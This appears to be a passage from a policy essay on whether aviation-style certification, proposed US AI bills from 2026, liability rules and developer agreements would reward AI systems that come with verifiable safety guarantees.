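ARIA compared its proposed guarantees to safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, according to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024). Aviation is the more useful comparison because aircraft makers compete fiercely and still have to meet strict rules.

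Regulators expect any failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can establish this by test flights alone, since a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 114 years to cover a billion hours. Engineers therefore have to argue from the aircraft's design, for example by showing that two independent systems would both have to fail. Under the main standard for aircraft software, they also have to trace code back to written requirements, which is hard to do for a neural network. Since 2011, a supplement to that standard has let them use formal proofs in place of some tests.

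Aircraft certification rules reward structure without prescribing a particular design. An airline can't undercut its rivals by buying a cheaper, uncertified airliner, so a manufacturer gains little from skipping the required safety analysis. An AI regulator could get a similar effect by setting a risk limit too low for testing to confirm.

Certification does not remove competitive pressure. Boeing developed the 737 MAX while Airbus was winning orders for a rival aircraft, and Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra simulator training. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a fault in the new flight-control software. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Regulators had certified the design on the basis of a mistaken model of how people behave. Modelling human behaviour is also the hardest part of building a world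 model for AI.

Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, but an AI model that a company offers over the internet from another country is harder to block. Requiring approval works best for AI that controls something physical, such as a car or a power station, because a national regulator can keep an unapproved car or power station out of use.

### The bills of late 2026

The main US proposals focus more on testing models than on changing how developers build them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. Such evaluations would not favor a system with a safety proof over one without if both passed.

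The MONITOR Act goes furthest on licensing, since it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This requirement could favour verifiable designs if the regulator set a limit like aviation's. If the regulator asked only for good test results, the requirement would mostly delay every developer. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so it would give developers even less reason to change their designs.

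The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for unintended harm that their models cause to third parties, which would give a safety guarantee a cash value. Suppose a company has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage. Its expected liability is £10 million a year, and it should be willing to pay up to that for a proof that removes the risk. But if the company is worth only £1 billion, it can't lose more than that, so the proof is worth at most £1 million a year to it. Liability therefore encourages verification least for the very large disasters that guaranteed safe AI is mainly meant to prevent.

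Other proposals are even less specific about design. The signatories of ARI's letter asked the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, but they did not ask for any particular kind of system. In September Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence, whether structured or not. That proposal and two other Senate plans had no timetable for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

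Competition also affects which rules companies support. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and puts the company's business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The article is an opinion piece, but it gives reason to doubt that the leading developers will ask for rules their own models could not meet.

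Audits may arrive before any of these laws. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could accept a proof as evidence, which would reduce the testing required of a developer with a verifiable system. But Ammann points out that an outsider who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system actually in use. ARIA is funding research on this problem, including ways to check a proof without seeing a company's secrets.

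### Agreements to slow down

Developers have also proposed slowing their own work. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A delay gives all safety researchers a little more time, which helps Tegmark and Omohundro more than researchers whose methods are already in use. But it does not make verifiable systems more profitable than ordinary ones.

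The agreement that Dalrymple still considers realistic would also leave the choice of design open. He would like the United States and China to stop releasing the weights of their most capable models and to offer them only behind filters that block dangerous requests. Both countries could accept this because they could keep racing. The filters would make misuse harder without requiring anyone to prove anything about the models themselves.

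A proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman could do more for verifiable designs. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. If other developers accepted a proof as a better safeguard than test results, a company with a verifiable system could move ahead while its rivals waited. Safety would then bring a competitive advantage, contrary to what the objection assumes.

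Much would depend on how they measured ability. OpenAI suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that this measure is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A limit based on this measure would also be a poor fit for Bengio's Scientist AI, which is meant to predict well without having goals. A developer could reach the limit with a harmless predictor and have to stop, while a rival used reinforcement learning to turn a weaker predictor into a more capable agent.
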